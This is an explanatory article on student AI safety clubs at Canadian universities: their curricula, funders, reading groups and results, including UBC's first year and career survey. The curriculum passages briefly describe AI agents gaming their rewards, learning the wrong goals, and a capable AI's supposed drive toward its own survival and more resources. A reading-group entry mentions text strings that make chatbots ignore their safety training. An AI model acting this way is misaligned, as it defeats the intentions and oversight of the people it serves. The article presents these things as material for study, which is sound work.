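# Student AI safety groups at Canadian universities, 2022 to 2025

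## What a student AI safety group does and who supports it

A student AI safety group is a university club whose members study how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, up to and including the loss of human control over AI systems. AI safety includes both policy work and technical research. Alignment is the part that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Between 2022 and 2025, students at McGill, Waterloo, Victoria, British Columbia and Toronto started groups that followed an existing format. The courses, mentoring schemes and much of the money for such clubs came from a small network of organizations in Britain, France and the United States. These organizations specialize in field-building, which means bringing more people into a field through courses, mentoring, events and grants.

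### What the members do

A typical group consists of a few volunteer organizers and the people who respond to their posters. Its main offering is an introductory fellowship, an unpaid course of about eight weeks with set readings and weekly discussions in small groups. Students who want more can join a reading group on newer papers. Groups also host socials, usually with free food, and talks by visiting researchers. Some offer a programming course or a research project.

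A student group's introductory program can be large. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by the student group AISI (unrelated to the British government institute with the same initials), reports over 160 applications in a year for the group's introductory fellowship and 16 cohorts of six to eight students, each meeting for ninety minutes a week. After six weeks, students could apply to the group's research programs.

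Most groups start with one or two people, and starting is the hard part. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a 2026 project that looks for potential founders at American universities, lists two difficulties for founders. They need the nerve to speak in public and become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. They also need time, which the students best suited to the job have already committed to other things.

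### One week of an introductory fellowship

Many groups copied a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks, not just the ones it trained on. The course began at EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Richard Ngo designed the curriculum and Dewi Erwan ran the program. According to EA Cambridge's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, a round in 2021 drew about 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world. According to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the same team ran the 2023 round under the new name BlueDot Impact, with a workload of around four hours a week.

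For the second week of the 2022 edition of *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, on goals and misalignment, for example, Ngo asks students to set aside about two hours before the meeting for one exercise and four core readings, which Ngo estimates take 90 minutes in all. The first reading, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AI systems that earned their reward without doing the job. In a racing game, a boat went round in circles hitting the same bonus targets and never finished the race. The programmers had rewarded the wrong thing, a fault called reward misspecification.

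Lauro Langosco and colleagues describe a different fault. They trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the far end anyway. Here the reward was right and the agent had still learned the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization. Next comes a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on the claim that almost any goal would give a capable AI reason to want the same few things, among them its own survival and more resources. The last reading is a paper of Ngo's own on how these problems might arise in systems trained by deep learning. One of the exercises asks why Krakovna's agents are not examples of goal misgeneralization. (The boat pursued exactly what its reward paid for.)

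Then four to six students meet a facilitator for an hour and a half of discussion, with no lecture. The facilitator has a list of prompts that the students don't need to prepare for, such as whether a chess program has the goal of winning, whether a corporation has goals in the same sense, and to what extent humans are misaligned with evolution, which "trained" them to leave descendants. Ngo expects most people to be confused by some of the readings and treats the meeting as the place to sort that out. After the seventh week, the students spend several weeks on a project of their own and present it at a final session.

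In a comment under EA Cambridge's announcement, a former participant complained that the required readings for this week assumed AGI would have large-scale goals, when that was one of the points in dispute. Ngo agreed and swapped in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that argues the point. By the 2022 edition, Carlsmith's report was optional again.

Two hours of homework is a lot for students with midterms, so some organizers assign none. A resource list from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), which supports effective altruism groups, points to a version in which students do all the reading during a single two-hour session. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from the student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a 2026 course that runs for eight weeks, also with no work between meetings. Students presumably read less this way, but the facilitator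 can count on everyone having done the reading.

### Three curricula

AGI Safety Fundamentals is a course of selected readings by other writers. The first half covers the reasons for concern, and the second half covers proposed remedies: learning from human feedback, breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Students need no background in machine learning, only some ease with basic statistics and mathematical notation. Ngo states that the curriculum does not aim to teach practical programming or machine-learning skills, and he refers students who want them to other resources.

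*AI Safety Atlas* is a textbook that covers similar ground in a single voice. Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) wrote it at the French Center for AI Safety. Its nine chapters begin with what AI systems can do and what might go wrong (misuse, misalignment, and broader systemic risks), move on to strategies and governance, and end with five technical chapters, from evaluations to interpretability. The opening chapters require little background, while the later ones cover particular problems in more depth than an eight-week introduction can.

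*AI Safety Atlas*, a funding appeal on Manifund for a book of the same name, argues that each newcomer wastes hours piecing together the same understanding from scattered posts. It contrasts the book with BlueDot's method of selecting the best existing explanations and with programs such as ARENA that concentrate on hands-on work. The appeal claims over 400 students in six months, including 30 to 50 at the University of British Columbia. It also reports that readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 and the older ones 3.7.

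ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time programming course in London that lasts four to five weeks. Its organizers publish the exercises for anyone to use. Participants mostly work in pairs. They build and train a small GPT-2-style language model, look inside it for the mechanisms behind its behaviour, train agents by reinforcement learning, and write tests for dangerous abilities. ARENA (2025) looks for applicants who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability.

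In its report on the mid-2026 round, ARENA (2026) describes its program as "not a true entry-level" one. Of the 571 people who applied, 26 finished. Those 26 estimated that they would have needed almost ten weeks to learn the material unsupervised, which is a long time for a student club whose members have evenings rather than working days. But one participant credited the program less with speed than with "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", and a club can provide some of that by booking a room and getting a few classmates together.

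### The argument for groups, and the doubt about them

Organizers in the early 2020s argued that student groups took little money or time to run and could reach people before they chose a career. They believed the field was short of engineers, policy analysts and competent administrators as well as researchers. Universities had many potential recruits, most of whom, even in computer science, had never heard of AI safety. The readings were free and came with a facilitator's guide, so a student who knew them could run a group of five with an application form, some snacks and one evening a week. Someone busier could spend an hour or two advertising the Cambridge course to classmates. Some organizers advised leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity to look more mainstream.

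A student who enters the field and brings in three others adds four people to it instead of one. In UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, a founder of the University of British Columbia's group gives this multiplier effect as one of the arguments for starting it. Stanford AI Alignment's *The Tree of Life* depicts the whole process of bringing students into the field as a tree, in which a wide pool of students narrows to those with the interest and aptitude, who then move through training into jobs and professional networks.

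It is uncertain how much these groups affect what students do afterwards. A student may enjoy eight weeks of discussion about AGI and then take the software job they would have taken anyway. One critic in the same circles thought that fewer than 1% of a group's members would be able to get jobs in AI safety, and that such a community would be hard to sustain and would take up much of its organizers' time. The figure was a guess, and even if it is right, the value of a group depends on how much time it takes. One recruit per hundred members might justify a few evenings, but not two years of an able student's spare time.

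A related complaint is that discussion groups mainly make students better at discussion. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* urges groups to put projects and skills first. In the comments, one reader proposed requiring students to complete a training program before joining any research. The reader warned that relabelling AGI Safety Fundamentals as that program would be misleading, because the program would need coding assignments and far more technical content. But a group that teaches machine learning well also gives its members skills that are useful for building more powerful AI, and it cannot control how they use them.

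### Who pays

In the early 2020s, the main funder was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It supported student organizers directly through its University Organizer Fellowship and also funded events for students. Its *Global Challenges Project General Support 2024* (2024) records a grant of $441,000 for student workshops on the risks from AI and biotechnology, following earlier support in March 2023.

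The recipient, the Global Challenges Project, ran three-day residential workshops for students who had met these subjects and were wondering what to do about them. In 2025 it charged $35 per person, including meals and lodging, and sent participants preparatory reading. It planned six workshops that year in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley, and Canadian students could request travel money for the American ones. Campus organizers could send keen students to a workshop after the eight-week program. Late in 2025 the project's leaders moved on to other work and Kairos took it over. Topaz, writing for Kairos, estimated that the workshops cost about as much per participant as Kairos's remote research-mentoring program.

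Kairos is a nonprofit, founded in mid-2024, that trains, mentors and funds the organizers of university AI safety groups. It began by advising them through its Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP), which paired each organizer with a more experienced one for three weeks or more to plan the semester. Kairos said it had helped organizers at over 35 universities. Open Philanthropy was already funding this kind of work. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*, a page in a grants database, lists $886,285 from Open Philanthropy to Kairos in October 2024.

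In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its own university program and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy's staff said they did this because they preferred to move small grants elsewhere when they could, and because they thought organizers did better with more active support than they had been able to give, which Kairos now seemed able to provide. They added that their view of the groups' value had not changed.

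*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 22 July 2025) describes a merger of Open Philanthropy's program with FSP that would let organizers get a mentor and a budget through one application. The Pathfinder Fellowship is for people who run groups and is separate from the introductory fellowships they run. Each group would receive $500 to start, then longer-term funding based on a budget written with the mentor's help. Some graduate students could also receive a stipend for their time. Fellows would get workshops, an online community and a library of articles on running a group. Experienced organizers who wanted money without mentoring could apply for a separate grant at any time of year.

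A club that was not a legal entity would also now spend its grant through a capped payment card from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, instead of having the money paid into an organizer's bank account, which could raise tax questions for the student. The Initiative is a charity that acts as the legal and financial home for such groups.

Kairos expected the bar for admission to be "by and large" similar to that of Open Philanthropy's program, with slightly different criteria that the announcement did not list. It promised similar levels of funding. A later call for applications required fellows to be leading a university group or planning to found one, and according to Topaz they also needed a strong interest in AI safety and enough knowledge to explain its core concerns to a beginner. They could live anywhere in the world, so Canadians qualified on the same terms as Americans. For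 the autumn 2026 round, Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) requires each organizer to apply separately, which takes about an hour and includes recording answers to two short questions.

Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100, and that Kairos has raised $50 million for two years of work across all its programs. Kairos plans to pay regional organizers who would each look after several groups. The $50 million came from Coefficient Giving, so although the handover changed whom student organizers deal with, the money still comes largely from the same source. If Coefficient Giving changed its mind, every campus that depends on its funding would be affected.

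### The Canadian setting

Canada's three national AI institutes might have taken an interest in student groups. They are Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton, and the federal government's AI strategy, launched in 2017, rests on them. Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, and Geoffrey Hinton helped to found Vector. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, and Bengio and Hinton have since become prominent voices on its dangers. The Atlas opens with a passage from Hinton on taking existential risk "seriously, as I now do". The first week of Ngo's reading list includes an essay by Richard Sutton, Amii's best-known researcher. A student in Montreal or Toronto could therefore complete an introductory fellowship near some of the researchers whose work and warnings had prompted it. But the institutes support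 machine-learning research in general and are built around professors and their graduate students, whereas many members of campus reading groups are undergraduates who have yet to take a course in the subject.

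## The first reading groups and clubs, 2021 to 2024

The Toronto AI Safety Reading Group is a joint initiative of the Vector Institute, which is one of the national institutes, and the University of Toronto's computer science department and Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. It is open to anyone but not aimed at undergraduates. Its first listed meeting was on 26 February 2021, earlier than any dated record of a student club at McGill, Waterloo or Victoria. The current organizers, Toryn Klassen and Sheila McIlraith, announce sessions on a mailing list, and one person usually presents a paper or topic. The group met 10 times in 2021, 6 times in 2022, 14 times in 2023, 13 times in 2024 and 7 times in 2025. It had met 5 times in 2026 by late November.

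Many of the early sessions dealt with agents that learn from rewards. In October 2021 Sandhya Saisubramanian spoke on negative side effects, the damage an agent does because its reward doesn't penalize it. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Other sessions covered reward learning, in which a machine works out what a person wants. In March 2022 Eric Langlois presented an argument by Rohin Shah and colleagues that a machine should keep learning a person's wishes while it helps, instead of settling on a reward before it acts.

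Only one session in 2021 was about language models. The group last discussed side effects in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and from March most sessions were about language models. Andy Zou explained how to find strings of text that make chatbots ignore their safety training, and Stephen Casper covered the limitations of training models on human feedback. Policy also took up more of the program. The group discussed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, in September 2024, and Sören Mindermann presented the International AI Safety Report in 2025 and again in 2026.

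Students could attend all of this, and some of the presenters were probably students. The organizers list presenters by name but not position, so the number of students among them is unknown. Lev McKinney presented most often, five times between 2022 and 2026.

### McGill's club

AI Alignment McGill was a student club from the start. It describes itself as a club of "alignment enthusiasts" at the university and in Montreal that runs reading groups, hosts hackathons and builds software related to alignment. One of its organizers was an undergraduate who also helped run McGill's effective altruism club.

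AI Alignment McGill adopted Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus for its reading group and cut the weekly meeting from ninety minutes to an hour. According to its sign-up form, three to six participants and a facilitator would meet in person each week for seven weeks, with one to two hours of readings and exercises at home before each meeting. The club kept the form open permanently and listed the starting date as undecided, so it is unclear how many times the course ran or how many students finished it.

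The club's founding date is also missing from the record, but the club existed by the spring of 2023, when three members built AlignmentSearch, a chatbot the club calls its first project. The earliest dated evidence is in AISafety.info's *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), a set of slides dated 13 April from a volunteer-run website that answers beginners' questions about AI risk. The slides list the "McGill Team's AlignmentSearch" as one of five chatbots to demonstrate. By then, the club could have been running reading groups for months or been only a few weeks old.

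### How AlignmentSearch worked

The students built the chatbot for a competition. In *speed running everyone through the bad alignement bingo* (2023), ArthurB, a user of the forum LessWrong, offered $5,000 for the best such chatbot finished by the end of March. ArthurB had noticed that newcomers to the debate about AI risk kept raising the same mistaken objections, and doubted that they would read the long essays that answered them. A chatbot with access to the essays could reply to each objection as it came up.

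AlignmentSearch did this in a few steps:

1. The students began with the Alignment Research Dataset, a ready-made collection of papers, forum posts and other writing on alignment. They dropped LessWrong posts that readers had voted below zero.
2. They cut the texts into blocks of around 220 tokens. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, so a block was about as long as a paragraph. Each block carried its author's name and its title, which let a user ask for one researcher's view of a subject.
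3. An OpenAI model turned every block into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Blocks with similar meanings get nearby coordinates even if they share few words. Embedding the whole collection, 1.2 gigabytes of it, cost about $50, because OpenAI had recently cut its prices.
4. When a user typed a question, the program embedded the question in the same way and looked for the blocks nearest to it.
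5. The program then put those blocks into a prompt for ChatGPT, together with the question and instructions on how to cite. ChatGPT wrote an answer with links to the sources.

For follow-up questions, the program also sent the user's last four queries and ChatGPT's most recent reply. It could not send much more because the source texts took up most of the limited space in a prompt. Users who didn't want a written answer could look at the raw search results instead.

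The method, retrieval-augmented generation, dates from 2020, and the students did not claim to have invented it. They contributed the subject matter. They reported answers far better than those of ChatGPT alone and at least as good as those of GPT-4 and Bing, which were much stronger systems at the time. This was their impression from trying it out, and they published no scores.

The chatbot also had weaknesses. Its collection ended in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The students had not added any defence against users who tried to get it to ignore its instructions, although it refused the crudest attempts. One early user found that it struggled with basic questions. Asked why people think AI is an existential risk, it mentioned humans being turned into paper clips, then said that some people find the danger too vague to worry about, and cited the same source for both points. The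 students agreed that such errors happened and were a problem, but said they saw fewer when the program searched the full collection, which they had not yet put online. Readers could use the citations to check an answer, though beginners were the least likely to do so.

ArthurB gave the prize to another user, laserfiche, and called the winning entry both the best and the only one. That remark is hard to explain, because the McGill students, another developer and the AISafety.info volunteers also posted entries under the announcement. One reader there doubted the whole idea and thought a carefully edited list of answers would be more valuable than even a fairly good chatbot.

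AISafety.info's volunteers eventually combined the two. On 22 December 2023, *AI Safety Chatbot* (markov, 2023) announced a prototype that built on AlignmentSearch. The volunteers had updated the collection, removed low-quality material and arranged for new articles to be added regularly. Their version offered answers at three levels of difficulty and defined jargon when the user hovered over it. Below each generated answer, it suggested further questions with answers written by people, on a darker background so that users could tell them apart. The volunteers warned users that the chatbot could still make things up.

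The McGill students later directed users of their own site to this newer chatbot. The chatbot was still part of AISafety.info when Olivier Coutu presented the website in Montreal at *Introducing aisafety.info*, an event advertised by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. Four people attended, according to the event page.

### The club now, and Mila's reading group

There is little evidence of what the McGill club has done since. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a 2026 copy of the directory on AISafety.com, lists it as "Active", with reading groups and hackathons during the semester. But AI Alignment McGill's own page on the Alignment Forum, which names its organizers, lists no past or upcoming events. Student clubs often advertise on Discord or on posters, so the empty page is only weak evidence that the club is inactive. The directory's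 rating is the best available evidence that the club still exists, but there is no date showing when anyone last checked it.

Mila, a short distance from McGill, has an *AI Governance Reading Group* on the laws, standards and institutions that control how people build and use AI. It is for researchers and students from any background, including people who know little about the subject. The group meets every two weeks, alternating between discussions of a paper everyone has read beforehand and talks by a speaker presenting research. On 5 February 2026 the group discussed how much AI companies should have to disclose so that the law can hold them to account, and the main reading was a paper on New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Alan Chan, who had led a session on governance at the Toronto group in September 2023, spoke two weeks later.

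Only those two sessions have dates, and the group's starting date is unknown, so it may not have existed before 2025. Other reading groups at Mila did. Critical Science (2025) began in March 2024 as Against Military AI, the institute's first reading group on AI in warfare. It also met every two weeks, held a workshop in December 2024 and broadened its topics in April 2025.

Tamara Paris, one of the two organizers of Mila's governance group, is a first-year doctoral student at McGill and Université Paris Cité. Paris works on ways to verify companies' claims about their AI systems with the help of cryptography. Apart from Paris's studies at McGill, no document connects the group with the McGill club, and nothing suggests that Paris has belonged to the club.

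Others in the city have wondered about such connections. For a discussion evening titled *Quel rôle pour Montréal en sûreté de l'IA?*, the Montréal AI safety, ethics, and governance community listed seven organizations, starting with Mila, and asked "do we actually function as a community, or are we just co-located?" The list, which ended with an ellipsis, did not include the McGill club.

### The Waterloo group's name

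The name of the student group at the University of Waterloo is hard to confirm. The Alignment Ecosystem Development directory lists a "Waterloo AI Safety Team (WAIST)" as inactive, with no website. Web searches find no page by the group under that name, and no group called "Waterloo AI Safety Initiative".

WAISI, the abbreviation that would fit that second name, stands in the same directory for the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative, which students in Madison founded in the spring of 2023. Anyone who has taken the W for Waterloo has probably confused the two groups. "Waterloo AI Safety Team" is therefore the better-supported name, though the only support is one line in a directory. When the team started, who ran it and what it did are unknown. Two students at nearby Wilfrid Laurier University founded the Waterloo AI Association because they believed the region still needed a community for AI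 safety and governance, so the team was evidently not well known locally by then.

One evening on the Waterloo campus is better documented. KWR, a local rationalist group, held two meetups on AI with EA Waterloo, the effective altruism group. The second was on alignment, and KWR's invitation, *AI Meetup 2/2*, gives the time and place as seven o'clock on a Thursday in the university's Quantum-Nano Centre. The invitation is undated, but one of the suggested readings came out on 19 April 2023, so the meetup took place after that. The organizers wanted to discuss whether people should be worried about AI, and if not yet, which developments ought to change their minds.

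The organizers asked everyone to read three pieces beforehand. The first was the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In the second, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a pause was not enough and that developers should shut the work down. The third complained that hardly anyone was working seriously on alignment. Newcomers could also read a non-mathematical explanation of how AI works. The required readings were a narrow selection for an evening about whether to worry about AI, since none of them argued that the worry was overblown.

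The Ethics of AI Society of Waterloo is older and much better documented, but it is not an AI safety group in the same sense. Matthew Silk founded it in January 2022 within the philosophy department's first course on the ethics of AI, which he taught. The society was then mostly inactive while Silk co-wrote a textbook, and it held its first public meeting on 5 October 2023. It says it has since grown to over a hundred members, including students, faculty and administrators from three universities. It has organized two symposia and planned a third for March 2026.

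Its members discuss how AI is affecting medicine, education, warfare and creative work, and how the public can keep some control over it. They want to avoid both "technological enthusiasm" and "doomsaying". Students could raise concerns there about losing control of advanced AI, but the group does not offer a course on alignment.

### Victoria's reading group

The fullest record of any of these early student groups comes from the University of Victoria. UVic AI, a general club for students interested in artificial intelligence, ran a reading group as one of several activities, so the group had a Discord server and potential members from the start. UVic AI's *AI Ethics Reading Group* lists 42 sessions with their topics, from 23 May 2023 to 3 June 2024. Despite its name, the group mostly read about AI safety.

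The group met every week for twelve weeks that summer and for another thirteen in the autumn, including Thanksgiving Monday. From late January 2024 it often met twice a week, with broader subjects on Mondays and mostly technical papers on Wednesdays. It stopped at the end of March, resumed in mid-May for four more sessions, and ended with a discussion of consciousness in machines and people.

The group began with a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and chose its readings as it went along. One week in July, each member skimmed a few texts from a shared list and pitched them to the others, who then picked one to read properly. Another week, everyone had to find something that argued against the "AI doomer" view, which is an easy way to keep a reading group from hearing only one side. The Waterloo meetup had no similar exercise.

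Much of the technical reading was in interpretability. Members spent two weeks on an introduction to "circuits", small groups of connected neurons in a neural network that together do an identifiable job. They spent four sessions on grokking, a puzzling phenomenon in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the rule behind them. In February they tried a demanding paper on the mathematics of transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, and they returned to it in May.

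In other weeks, the group covered the British government's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI's plan for controlling systems much smarter than people, and the Alberta Plan, a research program by Richard Sutton of Amii and his colleagues. The Alberta Plan is about how to build more capable agents, so it showed the group what a leading Canadian researcher hoped to achieve.

The list has no attendance figures for the 42 sessions. UVic AI has since closed the reading group without giving a reason, but says it could revive the group if enough students were interested. The club itself is still running, and the AISafety.com directory rates it "Very active", with AI safety as only part of its focus.

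### The national network

While these groups came and went on their own campuses, Wyatt was organizing nationally. In *New Canada AI Safety & Governance community*, Wyatt announced a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund, to "connect, expand and enable" the Canadian community working on the safety and governance of AGI. The larger aim was to make Canada a force for good in the development of very powerful AI. Wyatt had set up a Slack server and an events calendar and proposed some projects, and was about to send the first monthly newsletter.

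The network became AI Governance and Safety Canada, a nonpartisan nonprofit that anyone in the country can join. It also works with local organizers such as HorizonOmega, which names the network as its partner and runs a Montreal meetup on AI safety, ethics and governance with 72 past events. A student in Victoria or Waterloo could have found other interested Canadians through the network's Slack, but there is no record that the network helped start any of the campus groups or paid for their meetings.

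## The University of British Columbia group's first year, 2024 to 2025

In May 2024, Lucy and Josh, two undergraduates at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, went to a Global Challenges Project workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area. Talking to other students there who ran AI safety groups convinced the pair that they could start one too. UBC had a strong computer science program, but neither the campus nor the city had a visible AI safety community. Lucy and Josh had one year left before graduating. Most of what is known about that year comes from the long retrospective they wrote for UBC AI Safety afterwards, in which they are frank about what failed.

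The organizers first aimed to get one to three students "really excited about AI safety". Before term began, they went through Kairos's program for organizers, now the Pathfinder Fellowship, which helped them plan the year and apply for funding from Open Philanthropy. They knew few people at UBC who shared their interest, so they asked around at events, in online channels and at the effective altruism club until they had a team of four. Their launch event drew more than 50 people. Three guests offered to help that evening, and two of them had joined the core team by the end of the year.

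By then the group had 12 organizers, about 50 people had taken part in its programs, and more than 150 had joined its Slack server. These are the founders' own figures, but UBC AI Safety's page for an October social, which shows 60 people signed up, supports them. The founders attributed the interest to the growing popularity of chatbots, the size of the university (over 60,000 students) and the concern many students already felt about bias and fairness. Notices in department newsletters worked better than any other publicity. Stalls at two club fairs collected around 100 names but took a long time and often missed the most promising students.

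### Courses, reading groups and projects

The main program was a technical introduction, and 58 people applied in the first term. The organizers accepted 32 and sorted them into four groups by when they were free and roughly how much they knew. Each group met on campus for two hours a week, with a free dinner. The students read part of the AI Safety Atlas in silence for about an hour, then discussed it for another, and had no homework. The founders were unsure whether one textbook was better than a mix of sources like BlueDot's. The Atlas stays at a fairly even level of difficulty, whereas a mix that follows a simple blog post with a technical paper can leave the same student bored one week and lost the next. But a couple of students said they wanted to hear more than one point of view.

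In the second term, 26 people applied and the organizers ran two groups. Organizers at other universities had told the founders that interest usually falls in the second term, which is a reason to launch a group in September. Attendance held up well compared with other groups, perhaps because the group served free meals, which few UBC clubs do. Only one first-term student wanted to lead a group in the second term, fewer than the founders had hoped. Such low conversion seems to be common. AISI, the student group at Georgia Tech, estimates that fewer than 20% of the people who take its introductory course become engaged members.

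UBC's group had nobody to lead a full course on AI governance, so it ran a weekly drop-in policy reading group. About five people came each time. They discussed California's vetoed AI safety bill, the European Union's AI Act and Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, and later China's policies and competition law. The facilitators spent two to four hours preparing each session, a lot of work for so few participants, and the founders advise other groups to run something that requires more commitment. A looser discussion group, on topics the participants suggested, drew six to nine people. Their views were so varied that the conversation was hard to keep coherent, and the founders now recommend socials instead.

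In the second term Justice, a doctoral student in computer science, led a programming course based on the ARENA curriculum. The organizers accepted 15 of 26 applicants, and the class met on seven Thursdays from 5 to 9 p.m. Most students got only halfway through Chapter 0, which covers the basics of machine learning, largely because they had so little time. The sessions totalled 28 hours, less than one week of ARENA's own full-time course. Justice believed that other student groups got halfway through Chapter 1 on average, but those groups met for eight hours a week. The UBC students also arrived tired from a day of lectures, and Justice would have preferred eight hours on a Saturday or Sunday.

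Few participants dropped out, though other groups had warned the organizers to expect a sharp decline. Justice credited luck and food. He also let people come late or leave early. Students worked alone unless two were stuck on the same problem, so each solved nearly all the exercises without help. The group's dinners cost 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a head, so feeding 15 people for seven weeks would have cost at most about $1,400. A couple of participants kept meeting weekly over the summer. Justice thought the course was a better use of his time than the teaching-assistant job he would otherwise have taken. He would rather have done paid safety research, but the Long-Term Future Fund had rejected his application, and he generally advised AI safety researchers to do research instead of running courses.

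The organizers tried twice to get students on the introductory course to do a short project. They first offered an optional one during reading break, the mid-term week without classes. A few students expressed interest, but none did one. The organizers then held something like a small hackathon, without mentors, in the week before final exams, and two people came. The founders blamed the timing and the lack of mentors, and concluded that they could have made the project compulsory and said so from the start. That might have worked, but might also have put off some of the 58 applicants.

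### The career survey

Josh had started the group partly on the optimistic theory that students put so little thought into choosing a career that strong arguments about AI risk might be enough to redirect many of them. At the first and last sessions of the first-term introduction, the organizers asked students how far they agreed with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." Students answered anonymously on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

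| | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 22 | 3.41 | 3.5 |
| Session 7 | 16 | 3.69 | 3.5 |

With an even number of answers, a median of 3.5 means that half were 3 or lower and half were 4 or higher. So half the respondents agreed with the sentence when they arrived, and half of those who answered at the end still did not. Josh concluded that the course might have had a modest effect on career plans but probably not a big one. He had led sessions and didn't get the impression that people were changing their plans. He forgot to repeat the survey in the second term.

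Even the small rise in the mean may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because six fewer people answered at the end. If those six had averaged about 2.7 at the start and everyone else had given the same answers both times, the mean would have risen by the same amount. Dropouts could also have hidden a larger effect if the keenest students left, but that seems less likely.

The founders also knew of about seven former participants who were working in AI safety by the summer of 2025, and several more who were applying for jobs, internships or training. They guessed that the group had influenced at least some of these decisions. Before the year began, they had hoped that within two years at least four people would be working on AI safety because of the group. The seven would exceed that target only if most of them had chosen this work because of the group.

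Some people connected to the group were already well on their way to working in AI safety. At a dance class, Lucy started talking about AI with a man who knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later won places on MATS, a research training program, and on Anthropic's fellowship. The group can claim little credit for his success. Still, if all seven were among the roughly 50 people in its programs, and the group made the difference for only one of them, that would be 2% of participants, twice the maximum one critic of student groups had guessed.

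Josh had expected more. He believed AI had a double-digit percentage chance of causing human extinction within a decade, and was confused that participants did not seem to share his urgency. He suggested several reasons. Paid jobs in the field are scarce and competitive, and unlike Harvard and Berkeley, UBC had no well-placed alumni to point to. Some students had to think about money or their families' expectations. Others weren't convinced enough of the work's importance to train for it unpaid, and Josh thought people often need months or years to absorb the arguments about AI risk.

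### Which risks the group was for

Some of the students may have come to discuss something other than catastrophic risks. The organizers' worries ranged from extinction to autonomous weapons to deepfakes, so they decided to welcome all of these concerns while emphasizing catastrophic risks. As a result, the people who cared most about extinction were always outnumbered. Most members wanted to talk more about the harms AI was already causing, and the founders describe a "tug-of-war" over the subject. They later focused the programs on extreme risks but could not tell how well members received the change.

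A student who left the course determined to spend a career fighting biased hiring software would have had no reason to agree with the survey's sentence about global catastrophic risks. The founders list the group's openness to concerns like biased software among the reasons for its popularity, so the decision to include them may have both increased attendance and lowered the survey score.

The policy reading group shows how far apart the two views could be. In *AI Policy Reading Group 3*, an invitation from early 2025, Chris Tardy and Amy Au contrast a "vague risk and safety narrative", which they attribute to supporters of the AI race, with the United Nations' calls for international cooperation and science-based policy. Someone who had joined to prevent human extinction might have felt a little out of place, although Tardy and Au did not dismiss the subject and also chose to discuss the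 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired.

The founders advise groups that care mainly about catastrophic risks to start small, establish that focus, and expand later. Some groups state their focus at the outset. In *Our Mission*, the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard limits its aim to reducing catastrophic risks, and the University of Toronto's directory entry, *Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative (TAISI) St George*, describes the group as focused on long-term risks from advanced AI. A narrow focus suits a group that wants to send a few people into a specialized field. UBC's broader approach was probably better for getting many students to think about what AI might do to society, but Josh had hoped the group would lead students to careers in the field.

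### The case for a first research project

In a comment under AISI's review of its year, an organizer at the University of Chicago argues that one of the most valuable things a group can do is give able beginners their first research experience. SPAR, a program that matches students with research mentors, has become so competitive that even an impressive first-year student with no experience would probably not get in. At Chicago, experienced organizers manage student projects, and outside mentors need to give only a little time. The organizer estimates that a first project can bring a student about a year closer to qualifying for a job at an AI safety organization.

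The whole process would still take three years or more. The organizer accepts that this is too slow if transformative AI arrives around 2027, but argues that student groups have much more influence if it is five or more years away. The organizer also admits to believing that short timelines are less likely than most of their peers think, and suspects that this belief is why they come up with such arguments.

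The Georgia Tech organizers doubted that a first project would add much for most of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them, because they estimated that fewer than 5% had no previous exposure to technical research. They preferred to save the places for the strongest students and help them towards a first published paper on AI safety.

UBC's two failed sprints are weak evidence against the Chicago approach, because they were short and optional, and the second had no mentors. The founders themselves came to favor a similar approach. Their successors planned to add a project to every technical and governance course, such as a blog post or an attempt to reproduce a published result, and to offer ready-made project ideas with clear criteria for success. They also planned to list the skills that programs like SPAR require and match those skills to research openings at UBC.

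Supervision would be harder to arrange in Vancouver than in Chicago, where the university has an Existential Risk Laboratory. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* advertises the laboratory's ten-week research program for 2026. Georgia Tech's experience may be more useful to UBC, because its organizers had also found no professors actively interested in AI safety. They recruited faculty members as mentors anyway and had experienced students manage the projects. More than 30 students answered their call in April 2025, and six projects were running that summer.

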